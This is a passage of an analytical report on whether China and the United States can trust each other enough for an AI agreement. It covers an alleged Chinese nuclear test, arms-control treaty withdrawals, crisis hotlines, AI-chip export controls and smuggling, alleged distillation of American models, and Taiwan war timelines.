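This is a real improvement, and it lasted through long periods of bad relations. As in trade, Beijing changed its laws and stopped conspicuous acts of its own more reliably than it policed its companies. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether Beijing is unable to stop the remaining sales or uninterested in doing so. The same doubt would arise if a Chinese AI company broke a limit.

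### An alleged nuclear test

China conducted 45 nuclear tests between 1964 and 1996. It then declared a moratorium and signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which forbids nuclear explosions of any size. The United States stopped testing in 1992 and signed too. Neither has ratified the treaty, which cannot enter into force until they and seven other states do.

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, said that China had secretly conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had prepared for tests with yields equivalent to hundreds of tons of TNT (Hansler and Atwood, *US accuses China of secret nuclear test*, 2026). He accused the Chinese military of hiding its tests by "decoupling", which means setting off the device in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock. His colleague Christopher Yeaw later said that a station in Kazakhstan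 had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event near Lop Nur, China's old test site. Yeaw called it a probable explosion and said the signals did not look like mining (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test*, 2026).

The CTBTO, the organisation that runs the treaty's sensors, first replied that it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test. Eleven days later, the CTBTO (2026) added that its network had picked up two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart, at estimated positions nearly 60 kilometres from each other. Both signals were far weaker than that of a 500-tonne explosion, the smallest the network can identify with confidence, so the CTBTO could not determine their cause from the data. The two statements are compatible because the first had also given the 500-tonne limit.

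The Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR also found a small signal from the region. Its pattern could fit an explosion, but an earthquake can produce a similar one, and the two are especially hard to tell apart when only one good station has recorded the signal. NORSAR would neither confirm nor refute the allegation, Liang (2026) wrote in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. He also cites a 2012 study by the US National Academies of Sciences, which estimated that decoupling in rock could reduce a test's apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40. A 300-ton test at Lop Nur might therefore have looked like one of about 8 to 15 tons. According to the same study, tests between 100 and 1,000 tons could help a country improve its warhead designs, so a hidden 300-ton test could have been useful.

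China called the accusation "completely groundless" and said that Washington wanted a pretext to resume its own testing. In October 2025 Trump had said that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with others, and Yeaw confirmed in February that the country was ready to conduct low-yield tests, according to AFP's *US backs low-yield nuclear tests after China charges* (2026). The American government therefore had a motive to make the charge, but the charge could still be true. In an interview published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), the Chinese ambassador in Vienna relied on the CTBTO's first statement. That statement did not rule out a test too small for the network to identify, so it supports China less than he implied.

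The State Department's reports on whether countries, including the United States, keep their arms-control commitments are more cautious than DiNanno. In August 2019, the department said that China had "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments" in 2018, but it did not find a violation. In 2020, it raised concerns about digging at Lop Nur and China's lack of openness. In the 2024 edition, it again expressed concern about China's moratorium but identified no new compliance issue under the treaty, the Arms Control Association reported. The latest edition, the U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), did not mention Chinese testing, according to The War Zone's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges*. It did repeat an accusation that Russia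 had broken its testing commitments.

DiNanno's speech was the first direct American accusation that China had violated the test ban, nearly six years after the alleged explosion. Secrecy may explain the delay, since a former senior official told CNN that Washington had only just declassified the information. But the department had published a finding against Russia without releasing all its evidence. Unless Washington releases more evidence, the accusation should lower confidence in China only a little. In October, Daryl Kimball still called the seismic data inconclusive in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). Kimball directs the association, an American group that supports arms-control agreements.

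The treaty allows short-notice inspections that might settle the question, but only once it is in force. Yeaw says China refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as the United States allows near its own site in Nevada. If so, the refusal made suspicion harder to dispel, but it is weak evidence of a test because China might want to hide lawful weapons work too. In 2023 the head of the US nuclear-weapons agency suggested a narrower check. Countries would take radiation detectors to one another's "subcritical" experiments, which involve no self-sustaining chain reaction. They could then confirm that no nuclear explosion had taken place without learning much about the weapon.

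### Why China refuses nuclear limits

China has rejected three-way nuclear negotiations with the United States and Russia since Trump proposed them in 2019. Its foreign ministry calls the idea unreasonable and unrealistic because China's arsenal is so much smaller, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Face à Trump et Poutine, Xi Jinping réclame la destruction totale* (2026). AMAC's *Trump, Xi, Putin Hold First Nuclear Summit Amid Global Tensions* (2026) cites Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that China had 620 warheads in January 2026, Russia 5,420 and the United States 5,042. The Russian and American totals include retired warheads. Without them, each country has about 4,000.

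A limit that would suit the United States, Russia and China is hard to find. If they froze their arsenals, China would stay far behind, as it might under a cap on training compute. A common ceiling near 4,000 warheads would not constrain China for years, and one near 600 would require the other two to give up most of their weapons. Inspection would also be riskier for China. A country with few warheads relies partly on hiding them so that some would survive an attack, and even limited information about their locations could help an enemy.

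China's argument weakens as its arsenal grows. The United States says the stockpile has risen from roughly 200 warheads to more than 600, despite Chinese assurances of restraint. Beijing usually says it keeps its forces at the minimum level its security requires, but it has never said what that level is. Yeaw thinks China may reach parity with the United States within four or five years. Washington projects that China will have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, a figure DiNanno repeated in Japan Today's *U.S. accuses China of secret nuclear testing* (2026). Matching the American stockpile would take about four times that many, so Yeaw may have been counting only some kinds of weapon.

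The Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges the United States, Russia and China to pursue disarmament talks in good faith but sets no numerical limits, so a country that refuses to negotiate limits is not breaking any. As an alternative to numerical limits, China has proposed an agreement that no party would use nuclear weapons first. The United States has declined, partly because it wants to be able to threaten a nuclear response to a conventional attack on its allies. Inspectors also could not verify such a promise. In July 2024, China suspended arms-control talks with the United States over American arms sales to Taiwan, a dispute unrelated to the size of China's arsenal.

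China softened its position slightly in November 2026. At their meeting in Shenzhen, Xi, Trump and Russian president Vladimir Putin declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons (Global Times, *Full text*, 2026). Xi called for the complete prohibition and destruction of nuclear weapons, a formula Chinese leaders have used since at least 1999. Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* notes that the declaration has no deadline, negotiating format or commitment to a treaty. China has agreed to talk in a three-way format it used to reject, but it has not agreed to discuss limits on its own arsenal.

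### Agreements the United States left

Between 2002 and 2020 the United States left four major security agreements.

| Agreement | What it did | US exit | Main reasons Washington gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Restricted American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles | 2002 | It needed defences against hostile smaller states and terrorists |
| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | Limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions | 2018 | The limits expired too soon and did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups |
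| INF Treaty, 1987 | Banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | 2019 | Russia had deployed a banned missile, and China was free to build them |
| Open Skies Treaty, 1992 | Let members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another | 2020 | Russia had restricted some flights |

The United States withdrew from the ABM, INF and Open Skies treaties, all of which allowed members to leave after giving notice. It had the strongest case for leaving the INF Treaty, because its NATO allies agreed that Russia had broken it. But Washington also wanted missiles that the treaty banned, to counter China's, and it tested one 16 days after the treaty ended. The US complaint about Open Skies was also genuine, though most European members thought the treaty was still worth keeping.

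The Iran deal is the most troubling precedent for a country considering a bargain with Washington. Trump withdrew and restored sanctions even though international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main nuclear limits. By then Iran had shipped out most of its enriched uranium and opened its facilities to inspectors, and it could not take back what they had learned. China was a party to the deal, and the United States later imposed sanctions on Chinese companies for buying Iranian oil.

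Chinese diplomats have called the American withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal the root cause of the later nuclear crisis with Iran. When Washington left the INF Treaty, the Chinese foreign ministry said Washington's real purpose was to free itself from restrictions and gain a military advantage. Chinese nuclear scholars such as Wu Riqiang have focused more on missile defence, because interceptors might stop the few Chinese missiles that survived an American first strike. No treaty has limited those interceptors since 2002. A government that draws these lessons would want benefits that the next American president could not easily withdraw.

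The lessons drawn from these withdrawals are reasonable, but they also suit Beijing. China was not a party to any of the three treaties the United States left, and it refused to join a wider INF agreement. Its nuclear arsenal began growing rapidly nearly two decades after the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, so that withdrawal can explain only part of the growth.

Two later American decisions strengthen China's complaint. In July 2020 the United States reinterpreted the MTCR so that it could sell large drones more freely, having pressed China through the 1990s to follow the regime's guidelines. In September 2025 Putin said Russia could keep to the limits of New START, the last US–Russian nuclear treaty, after it expired if the United States did the same (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and the Trump administration said it would no longer observe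 the limits. The United States was entitled to stop, and Russia had already suspended the treaty's data exchanges.

Openly leaving an agreement does less immediate damage than cheating in secret, because the other side knows it has to respond. But the risk of an exit reduces the expected future benefits that make compliance worthwhile. If the yearly risk of war is 2 per cent, adding a 10 per cent yearly chance that one side will leave lowers the discount factor from 0.931 to 0.838. With a 30 per cent chance of detection, the largest gain from cheating that the agreement can deter then falls from 4.0 years' worth of benefits to about 1.6. A partner that expects an American exit therefore has more reason to cheat before it happens, even if Washington complies fully until then.

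### Calls that went unanswered

Hotlines require much less of a government than limits on weapons do, yet the US–China lines have been unreliable. The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of January 1998 set up regular meetings between the two armed forces about safety at sea and in the air. Officers could discuss past encounters at these meetings and try to prevent future ones, but the agreement did not create an emergency line.

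On 1 April 2001 an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged EP-3 landed on Hainan without permission. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, spent hours trying to reach senior Chinese officials, who did not take his calls. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days and released them after a carefully worded American letter of regret. The two armed forces did not discuss the collision under the 1998 agreement until September.

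In 2008 the two countries agreed on a Defence Telephone Link between the Pentagon and China's defence ministry. It gave them a secure line, but one side still had to request a conversation and the other had to accept. When Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China responded with large military exercises and cancelled talks between regional commanders, defence policy talks and the meetings under the 1998 agreement. Senior Chinese officers also reportedly ignored calls from the Pentagon.

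On 4 February 2023 the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory. Washington said the balloon was for surveillance, and Beijing said it was a civilian airship that had blown off course. Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart soon afterwards, but China refused, saying the shootdown had not created the right atmosphere. Washington had itself postponed a visit to Beijing by Secretary of State Antony Blinken the day before the shootdown. Regular military contacts resumed only after Presidents Biden and Xi met that November.

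Beijing has several reasons to leave a call unanswered, and better telephones would not address them. It can use silence as a punishment because it knows Washington wants to talk. Many Chinese officers also think hotlines make it safer for American ships and aircraft to operate near China, and they would prefer the Americans to find this risky. The defence minister does not command the PLA, which answers to the Communist Party's leadership, so the person the Pentagon calls may have neither the facts nor permission to speak. In 2001 Chinese leaders may have needed time to find out what had happened and agree on a position.

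The United States and Russia have a sturdier arrangement. Since 1988 they have run Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres, whose staff exchange written notices around the clock, including warnings of missile launches. After Russia suspended New START in 2023, it said it would continue the launch notices. These messages survive political disputes partly because they are routine and do not require a minister to negotiate. China has shown it can do something similar. In September 2024 it gave the United States some notice before firing a long-range missile into the Pacific.

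A US–China channel would be more reliable if duty officers had standing permission to acknowledge a written warning at once, while their leaders took longer to decide on a reply. Frequent test messages would show whether the line was working, which would make silence easier to interpret. At present, an unanswered call could mean anger, confusion or an order not to speak. Both governments would also have to agree not to suspend the channel as a punishment, which would require Washington as well as Beijing to stop treating contact as a reward for good behaviour.

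In Shenzhen, Xi called for mechanisms for crisis communication and prevention, the Associated Press' *The Latest* (2026) reported. Duty officers on the AI incident channel that the two governments agreed to set up in 2026 would also need quick access to the companies running the models. Otherwise, an official might promptly answer a call about an AI system attacking foreign networks but know nothing about the attack.

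## Export controls, smuggled chips and copied AI models

Since 2022 the United States and China have also fought over AI technology, mainly over who may have the chips that train AI models and who may copy the models. Most known cases of smuggling and copying are breaches of American law or of a company's terms of service, and none clearly shows the Chinese government breaking a promise, though American officials often cite them as proof that China cannot be trusted. The cases still matter to an AI agreement because they show how much Chinese developers want American technology and how long Washington takes to act when they get it.

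### Four years of changing chip rules

On 7 October 2022 the United States began to require licences for sales of advanced AI chips to China, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) recounts. The first rule covered chips that were fast and could exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, responded with the H800, a version of its H100 chip with slower connections, which complied with the rule's wording but defeated its purpose. DeepSeek says it used 2,048 H800s to train V3, the model underlying R1. In October 2023 the bureau dropped the connection-speed test, which brought the H800 under the controls, and Nvidia designed a much weaker chip, the H20.

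Washington has changed direction several times since then.

| Date | American decision | Effect on China's access |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for the most advanced AI chips | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Broader limits on performance; cover for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries | Tighter |
| December 2024 | Controls on advanced memory chips and more chipmaking tools | Tighter |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, a licensing system for the whole world | None, because Washington never enforced it |
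| April 2025 | Licences for the H20 | Tighter |
| July 2025 | Promise to license the H20 | Looser |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the H200 | Looser |
| November 2026 | Controls on remote access through foreign data centres | Tighter |

The H200 decision was the largest relaxation. BIS previously refused such exports to China by default, but under the rule in the Federal Register (2026) it judges each application separately. A chip qualifies for this review if its total processing performance (TPP), a measure of how much arithmetic it can do, is below 21,000. The H200's TPP is 15,832, more than three times the 4,800 at which controls normally begin. Exporters must certify that they will ship China no more than half as many of a given chip as they ship to American customers, and an independent American laboratory must test samples. Trump also said the government would take 25 per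 cent of the proceeds, which is hard to explain as a security measure.

The Commerce Department has approved the sale of about 880,000 chips of this class to Chinese buyers, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*, and the Pentagon has linked some of the buyers to the Chinese military. Far fewer chips may have arrived. Nvidia told investors on 17 November that it had stopped shipping licensed H200s to China, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Board Vote* (2026). *The Nvidia 'spy' was real, but China export controls are realer* (Tatlow, 2026) reports that hundreds of thousands of chips are stuck in Hong Kong and that the Communist Party does not want to depend on foreign suppliers.

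The January rule kept the presumption of refusal for Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so a Chinese company had a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Shanghai than for one it owned in Malaysia. But Chinese companies could still rent chips in Malaysian data centres owned by others, and many did. The Korea Times reports that Chinese technology companies lease about 65 per cent of data-centre capacity in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore.

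BIS filed its rule on such renting on 16 November 2026 and put it into force on the 19th, the day of the Shenzhen summit. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that gives companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo access to more than 12 million TPP. Linked data centres count as one. If a data centre will not identify its customers, BIS presumes the supplier knew. Chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil also need a licence, unless the recipient is American-owned.

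National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) converts the threshold into 758 H200s, or 223 of Nvidia's newer B300s. DeepSeek trained V3 in about two months on 2,048 chips, each roughly as fast at arithmetic as an H200. A company that rented just under the limit would need about five months for the same job, so the rule would slow such training but not prevent it. The rule also does not cover data centres inside the United States.

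More contentiously, BIS claims that its 2023 rule already barred much of this renting. WilmerHale points out that BIS had earlier advised that selling computing power was outside the export rules, because the provider shipped nothing to the user, and had supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access. A Chinese company that rented chips in Malaysia in 2024 therefore had good reason to think it was acting lawfully. If American officials now count those rentals as evasion, they are holding the company to a purpose that US rules had not clearly stated.

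### How restricted chips reach China

Smuggling usually begins with a sale that looks lawful. A shell company, which exists mainly to hide the real buyer, orders chips or complete servers and names itself as the final user. In a 2025 Florida case, prosecutors alleged that Janford Realtor, a firm that had never dealt in property despite its name, acted as the shell and helped send about 400 Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand.

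The smugglers then have to disguise the goods. Investigators in Texas broke up a ring that allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. Prosecutors say it exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of chips. In a much larger case in 2026, prosecutors charged three people connected with Super Micro, a Californian server maker, over sales of about $2.5 billion to a company in Southeast Asia. They allege that the buyer sent many of the servers on to China and that the conspirators put out dummy machines for auditors to inspect.

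Re-export is hard to detect because invoices and goods can take different routes. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said the chips one local company bought from Nvidia never entered Singapore. Officials there could see the purchase but could not inspect the chips.

The US government says it has charged 17 people in six investigations into the smuggling of chips worth billions of dollars, but prosecutions cover only the schemes that investigators found. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as their central figure. The wide range reflects how little is known about the scale of smuggling. Washington has since approved legal sales of about six times the central figure, in chips roughly as powerful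 as the H100s being smuggled in 2024. Officials who call the smuggled chips a grave danger need to explain why similar chips are not dangerous when sold under license.

### Why evading American rules is not breaking a Chinese promise

China never promised to enforce American export controls, and its own rules let the government forbid companies from complying with foreign restrictions it considers unjustified. Wong said that Singapore, a close American partner, does not enforce American export controls either, although it does not want smugglers to use its territory to evade them. Smuggling is therefore weak evidence about q, the probability that Beijing will keep its promises.

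Smuggling is better evidence about the other quantities in the compliance condition. If Chinese companies will pay smugglers and risk losing their suppliers to get more chips, the gain from cheating on a compute limit would probably be large too. Detection has been slow. The Commerce Department began investigating one suspected diverter in 2024, and two years later the government had announced no charges against it. In Gan's model, by comparison, a cheating follower needs at most 12 months to catch up with a leader that has paused. Treaty inspectors could work faster than American agents who depend on foreign police, but only if China gave them access.

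Members of Congress treat evasion of the export controls as a sign of Chinese intentions. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, grouped smuggling, foreign intermediaries and remote access as ways to "evade or outright violate" American controls (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The lawmakers' strongest argument is that Beijing could stop much of the smuggling if it wanted to. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese customs officers had begun strict checks for Nvidia chips, including smuggled ones, as Beijing tried to move companies to domestic suppliers. This suggests that the government had tolerated the earlier trade, though not that it had organised it.

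### Megaspeed and Nvidia

American officials suspect that Megaspeed International, a Singapore company with data centres in Malaysia, passed advanced Nvidia chips to Chinese companies. Megaspeed's assets grew from $32.9 million in 2023 to $2.98 billion in 2024, according to company records that Tatlow cites.

In November 2026 the Commerce Department and the Department of Justice (2026) took the unusual step of describing an open investigation into Megaspeed, to correct what they called inaccurate reports. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) summarises their account. Commerce asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and in June American and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list the same month, and the Justice Department later took over the criminal case. The two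 departments did not say which chips or rules were at issue. Singapore is investigating alleged false declarations about servers but did not find enough evidence to charge Huang. Megaspeed says its business is lawful, according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026).

The case became a scandal because some American officials suspected Alice Huang of working for Chinese intelligence, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had been in a relationship with her. (They are not related.) He had lobbied Trump to loosen the chip controls. NPR could not verify the claim and reported that it was unknown whether she had influenced his lobbying. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* relays a CNN report that officials disagreed about the evidence that China had recruited her. Attorney General Todd Blanche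 said investigators had reached no conclusion. China's state-run press has reported Blanche's statement alongside Jensen Huang's denials, as in Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026).

Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November. Nvidia's chair then said the board did not intend to bring him back (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*). Trump called for his return on 22 November, and the board reinstated him the next day. Nvidia said that input from senior levels of the US government had left the board confident that his return posed no national security risk. Its independent directors are continuing their own investigation. Trump, citing the attorney general, said officials had nothing to show that Huang had broken the law (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). Even if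 that is correct, it would not settle whether Megaspeed diverted chips.

Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). Senators pressed him on the contrast with his November 2025 statement that the company had found "no diversion", according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. He replied that Nvidia's investigations at the time had not led it to believe that Megaspeed was diverting chips. He also said that he had not believed Alice Huang was a spy and had never given her confidential information. House members who questioned Nvidia's general counsel in private said that the counsel had contradicted Jensen Huang, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate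 committee* (2026). The Senate committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he does not appear on 17 December.

If investigators confirmed all the suspicions, the case would show espionage and a breach of American law, but not a breach of the 2015 pledge, which covers only theft by hacking. It would also strengthen the evidence that Beijing itself, and not only Chinese companies, is willing to take risks to get advanced chips. Chinese officials may draw conclusions about American enforcement because the president intervened for a company's chief executive while his government was still looking into the company's exports.

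### Copying a model through its answers

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate the answers that a "teacher" model gives to many questions. Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model when the competitor's terms of service forbid it.

In February 2026 OpenAI told a US House committee that people linked to DeepSeek were bypassing its restrictions to collect its models' answers. Later that month Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 13 million to MiniMax. In April Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, accused groups based mainly in China of distilling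 American models on an "industrial" scale.

Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, data attached to the requests, and information from other firms. It also describes suspicious behaviour. DeepSeek's accounts allegedly asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind its answers step by step, which would be useful for training but is odd for an ordinary customer to request in bulk. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic has not published the underlying logs, and it has a commercial interest in the matter and campaigns for tighter chip controls. Still, the details are specific and resemble OpenAI's complaint, so Chinese companies probably did query the models on a large scale, though it is much less clear what they did with the answers.

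The best public measure of how much distillation can transfer comes from DeepSeek, which tested it with its own models in 2025. It took a mid-sized model made by the Chinese company Alibaba and trained it on 800,000 examples produced largely with R1. The student solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in a hard American mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead trained the same Alibaba model by trial and error, without a teacher, it reached 47 per cent. By that standard, 150,000 exchanges would be a modest help to DeepSeek, whereas MiniMax's alleged 13 million could matter a great deal. (Exchanges vary in length and quality, so the comparison is rough.)

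Distillation works well only when the student is already a strong model. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) found that weaker models trained on ChatGPT's answers copied its confident style but gained little factual knowledge. Even a strong student rarely overtakes its teacher by copying alone, so distillation is more useful for staying close behind the leader than for passing it. It would still weaken a cap on training compute, because the student benefits from the compute used to train its teacher, but only the student's own compute would count towards the cap.

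DeepSeek has said it did not deliberately train V3's base model on OpenAI's answers, although the web pages it collected contained some. China's foreign ministry called the White House's accusation groundless. Critics of the American companies say they trained their own models on other people's work without permission. Anthropic's complaint could still be true, but it is less sympathetic because the company agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

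US law is unsettled on whether distillation is illegal, though American politicians call it theft. Copyright is a poor fit because the US Copyright Office holds that text generated by an AI model without a human author has no copyright. A customer who uses a model's answers to train a rival model has usually broken a contract, and the developer can bring a civil suit. American trade-secret law allows reverse engineering, or studying a product to work out how it was made, but it does not allow misrepresentation, which might include opening thousands of false accounts. In 2020 a federal appeals court held that copying millions of insurance quotes from a public website could be trade-secret misappropriation, even though anyone could look up a single quote. No court has decided whether the same reasoning applies to an AI model's answers.

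Neither Anthropic nor Kratsios accused the Chinese government of running the campaigns. To show a breach of the 2015 pledge, Washington would have to establish both that distillation is theft and that the Chinese state conducted or knowingly supported it.

### A Google engineer's files

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, stole more than 2,000 pages of confidential material between 2022 and 2023. He pasted internal files into a note-taking program, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account, which helped him avoid notice. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together as a supercomputer, information he could not have obtained by querying Google's models.

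While still working at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and founded another. He also applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai, saying he would help China build computing infrastructure equal to the world's best. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage.

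To prove economic espionage, prosecutors had to show that the thief intended or knew that his theft would benefit a foreign government, but not that any Chinese official had asked for the files. The talent programme shows how the Chinese state can encourage such thefts without ordering them. It rewards people who bring back useful knowledge and may not check where they got it.

### Controls that followed truces

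Beijing's main grievance is that Washington agrees to calm a dispute and then adds restrictions. In May 2025 the two countries agreed in Geneva to suspend most of their new tariffs. A day later, the Commerce Department warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world could violate American rules. It later softened the wording. China said the warning undermined the Geneva agreement, though the agreement had not mentioned American chip controls.

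The affiliates rule caused a bigger dispute. The Entity List covers foreign organisations to which American companies may not export certain goods without a licence. On 29 September 2025, BIS extended the list's restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed organisations. Washington had a reasonable argument, since a listed company could otherwise buy restricted goods through a subsidiary, and the Treasury has long applied a similar test to financial sanctions. But the rule restricted thousands more companies at once, ten days after a conciliatory call between Trump and Xi, and Chinese officials saw it as bad faith.

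China could retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets for cars, missiles and wind turbines. It refines about 90 per cent of the world's supply. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, it began requiring export licences for seven of them. In Geneva it agreed to suspend its recent non-tariff countermeasures, but it was still slow to issue licences, and some carmakers stopped production for lack of magnets. Trump said that China had "totally violated" the agreement. This is a stronger complaint than most American charges about chips, because it concerns something China had agreed to do. China could answer that it had kept its licensing system and was merely processing applications. Foreign companies have heard similar replies about technology transfer.

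On 9 October 2025 China greatly expanded its controls, adding five more metals and announcing that foreign companies would need its permission to export goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of their value. It would individually review applications involving advanced chips or AI with potential military uses. The rules closely followed American chip controls, which also cover goods made abroad. Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff. At the end of October he and Xi agreed in South Korea to suspend the affiliates rule and the October rare-earth controls for a year, though China kept its April licensing system. They have since extended the wider truce to January 2027.

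The episode suggests that each country can now punish the other quickly. That could help enforce an AI agreement, since neither would have to wait for a court or an international body. But it would also put the agreement at risk from disputes over magnets or tariffs. The remote-access rule of November 2026, which tightened controls during a truce, fits the pattern Beijing complains about.

### Suspected back doors and fears of containment

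On 31 July 2025, two weeks after Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 again, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged security risks in the chip. The regulator suspected a back door, a hidden feature that would let an outsider track the chip or shut it down. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors or kill switches. China has published no evidence of either in the H20, and the accusation suited Beijing because it encouraged Chinese companies to buy domestic chips.

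The suspicion had some basis. The Chinese regulator cited proposals by American legislators to require exported AI chips to report their location. Snowden's documents had shown NSA staff opening parcels of American network equipment to install surveillance tools before delivery. In August 2025 Reuters reported that US officials had hidden tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers. Nvidia now plans to require some foreign data centres to use a tool that checks the location and identity of their chips. Chip tracking has also been proposed as a way to verify an AI agreement, but a country that suspects American chips are being used to spy on it will not readily accept a tracking tool from an American company.

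Beijing also claims, more broadly, that American talk of AI safety is a cover for containment. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China opposed the use of technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" to obstruct other countries' AI development. American statements give this claim some support. Three weeks before the first chip controls, Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. The January 2026 rule refers to the need to maintain American "technological superiority", and its conditions are meant partly to keep China's advanced computing from exceeding America's.

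Containment is not the only American motive. A government that wanted to hold China back above all else would not have approved the sale of 880,000 chips, and many American researchers who worry about AI safety have no role in export policy. A person can also sincerely fear both an AI disaster and Chinese military power. But the same Americans often argue for both safety limits and chip controls, as Amodei does, and Chinese officials cannot easily tell which concern comes first. They could learn more from an American offer to accept limits that also slowed American companies.

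## American assessments of when war over Taiwan might come

A government gains less from any agreement with a country it expects to fight soon. If the United States and China go to war, it will most likely be over Taiwan, a self-governing democracy of about 23 million people. China claims Taiwan and has never ruled out taking it by force. The United States sells Taiwan weapons but does not say whether it would defend the island.

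Since 2021 American officials have treated 2027 as a dangerous year, but they have made three different claims about it: that China wants the PLA to be ready to invade Taiwan by then, that China intends to attack by then, and that American forces should be ready for an attack by then. Any of these can be true without the others, because China can prepare for a war it has not decided to fight, and the United States can sensibly prepare for an attack it thinks unlikely.

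### A readiness date

The period to 2027 in which China might move against Taiwan is known as the Davidson window, after Admiral Philip Davidson, who commanded American forces in the Indo-Pacific. In March 2021 Senator Dan Sullivan asked him about his timeline for a conflict in the Taiwan Strait. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee's transcript, Davidson replied that Taiwan was one of China's ambitions and that "the threat is manifest during this decade, in fact, in the next six years". In that exchange he did not mention an invasion or the year 2027, and he did not make clear whether he meant China's ability to attack or its intention.

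Later accounts have made Davidson's testimony sound more precise than it was. Taipei Times (2025) says he told Congress that Xi had ordered the PLA to be ready to invade by 2027, but he did not say this in his answer to Sullivan. Davidson's own explanations have also varied. In 2023 he said he had also had in mind "many lesser things than an all-out invasion" (Taipei Times (2023)). Two years later he recalled warning of a possible invasion within ten years, or even six, but said nobody should take this as a definitive plan (Taipei Times (2025)).

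The claim about Xi's order comes from William Burns, then director of the CIA, who said in February 2023 that American intelligence showed Xi had told the PLA to be "ready by 2027 to conduct a successful invasion", according to Axios' *Taiwan 2027* (2025). Burns added that this did not mean Xi had decided to invade in 2027 or any other year. His statement is better evidence than Davidson's because it describes a specific order, though outsiders cannot check the intelligence and China has never confirmed it. China does have a public "Centennial Military Building Goal" for 2027, the hundredth anniversary of the PLA's founding.

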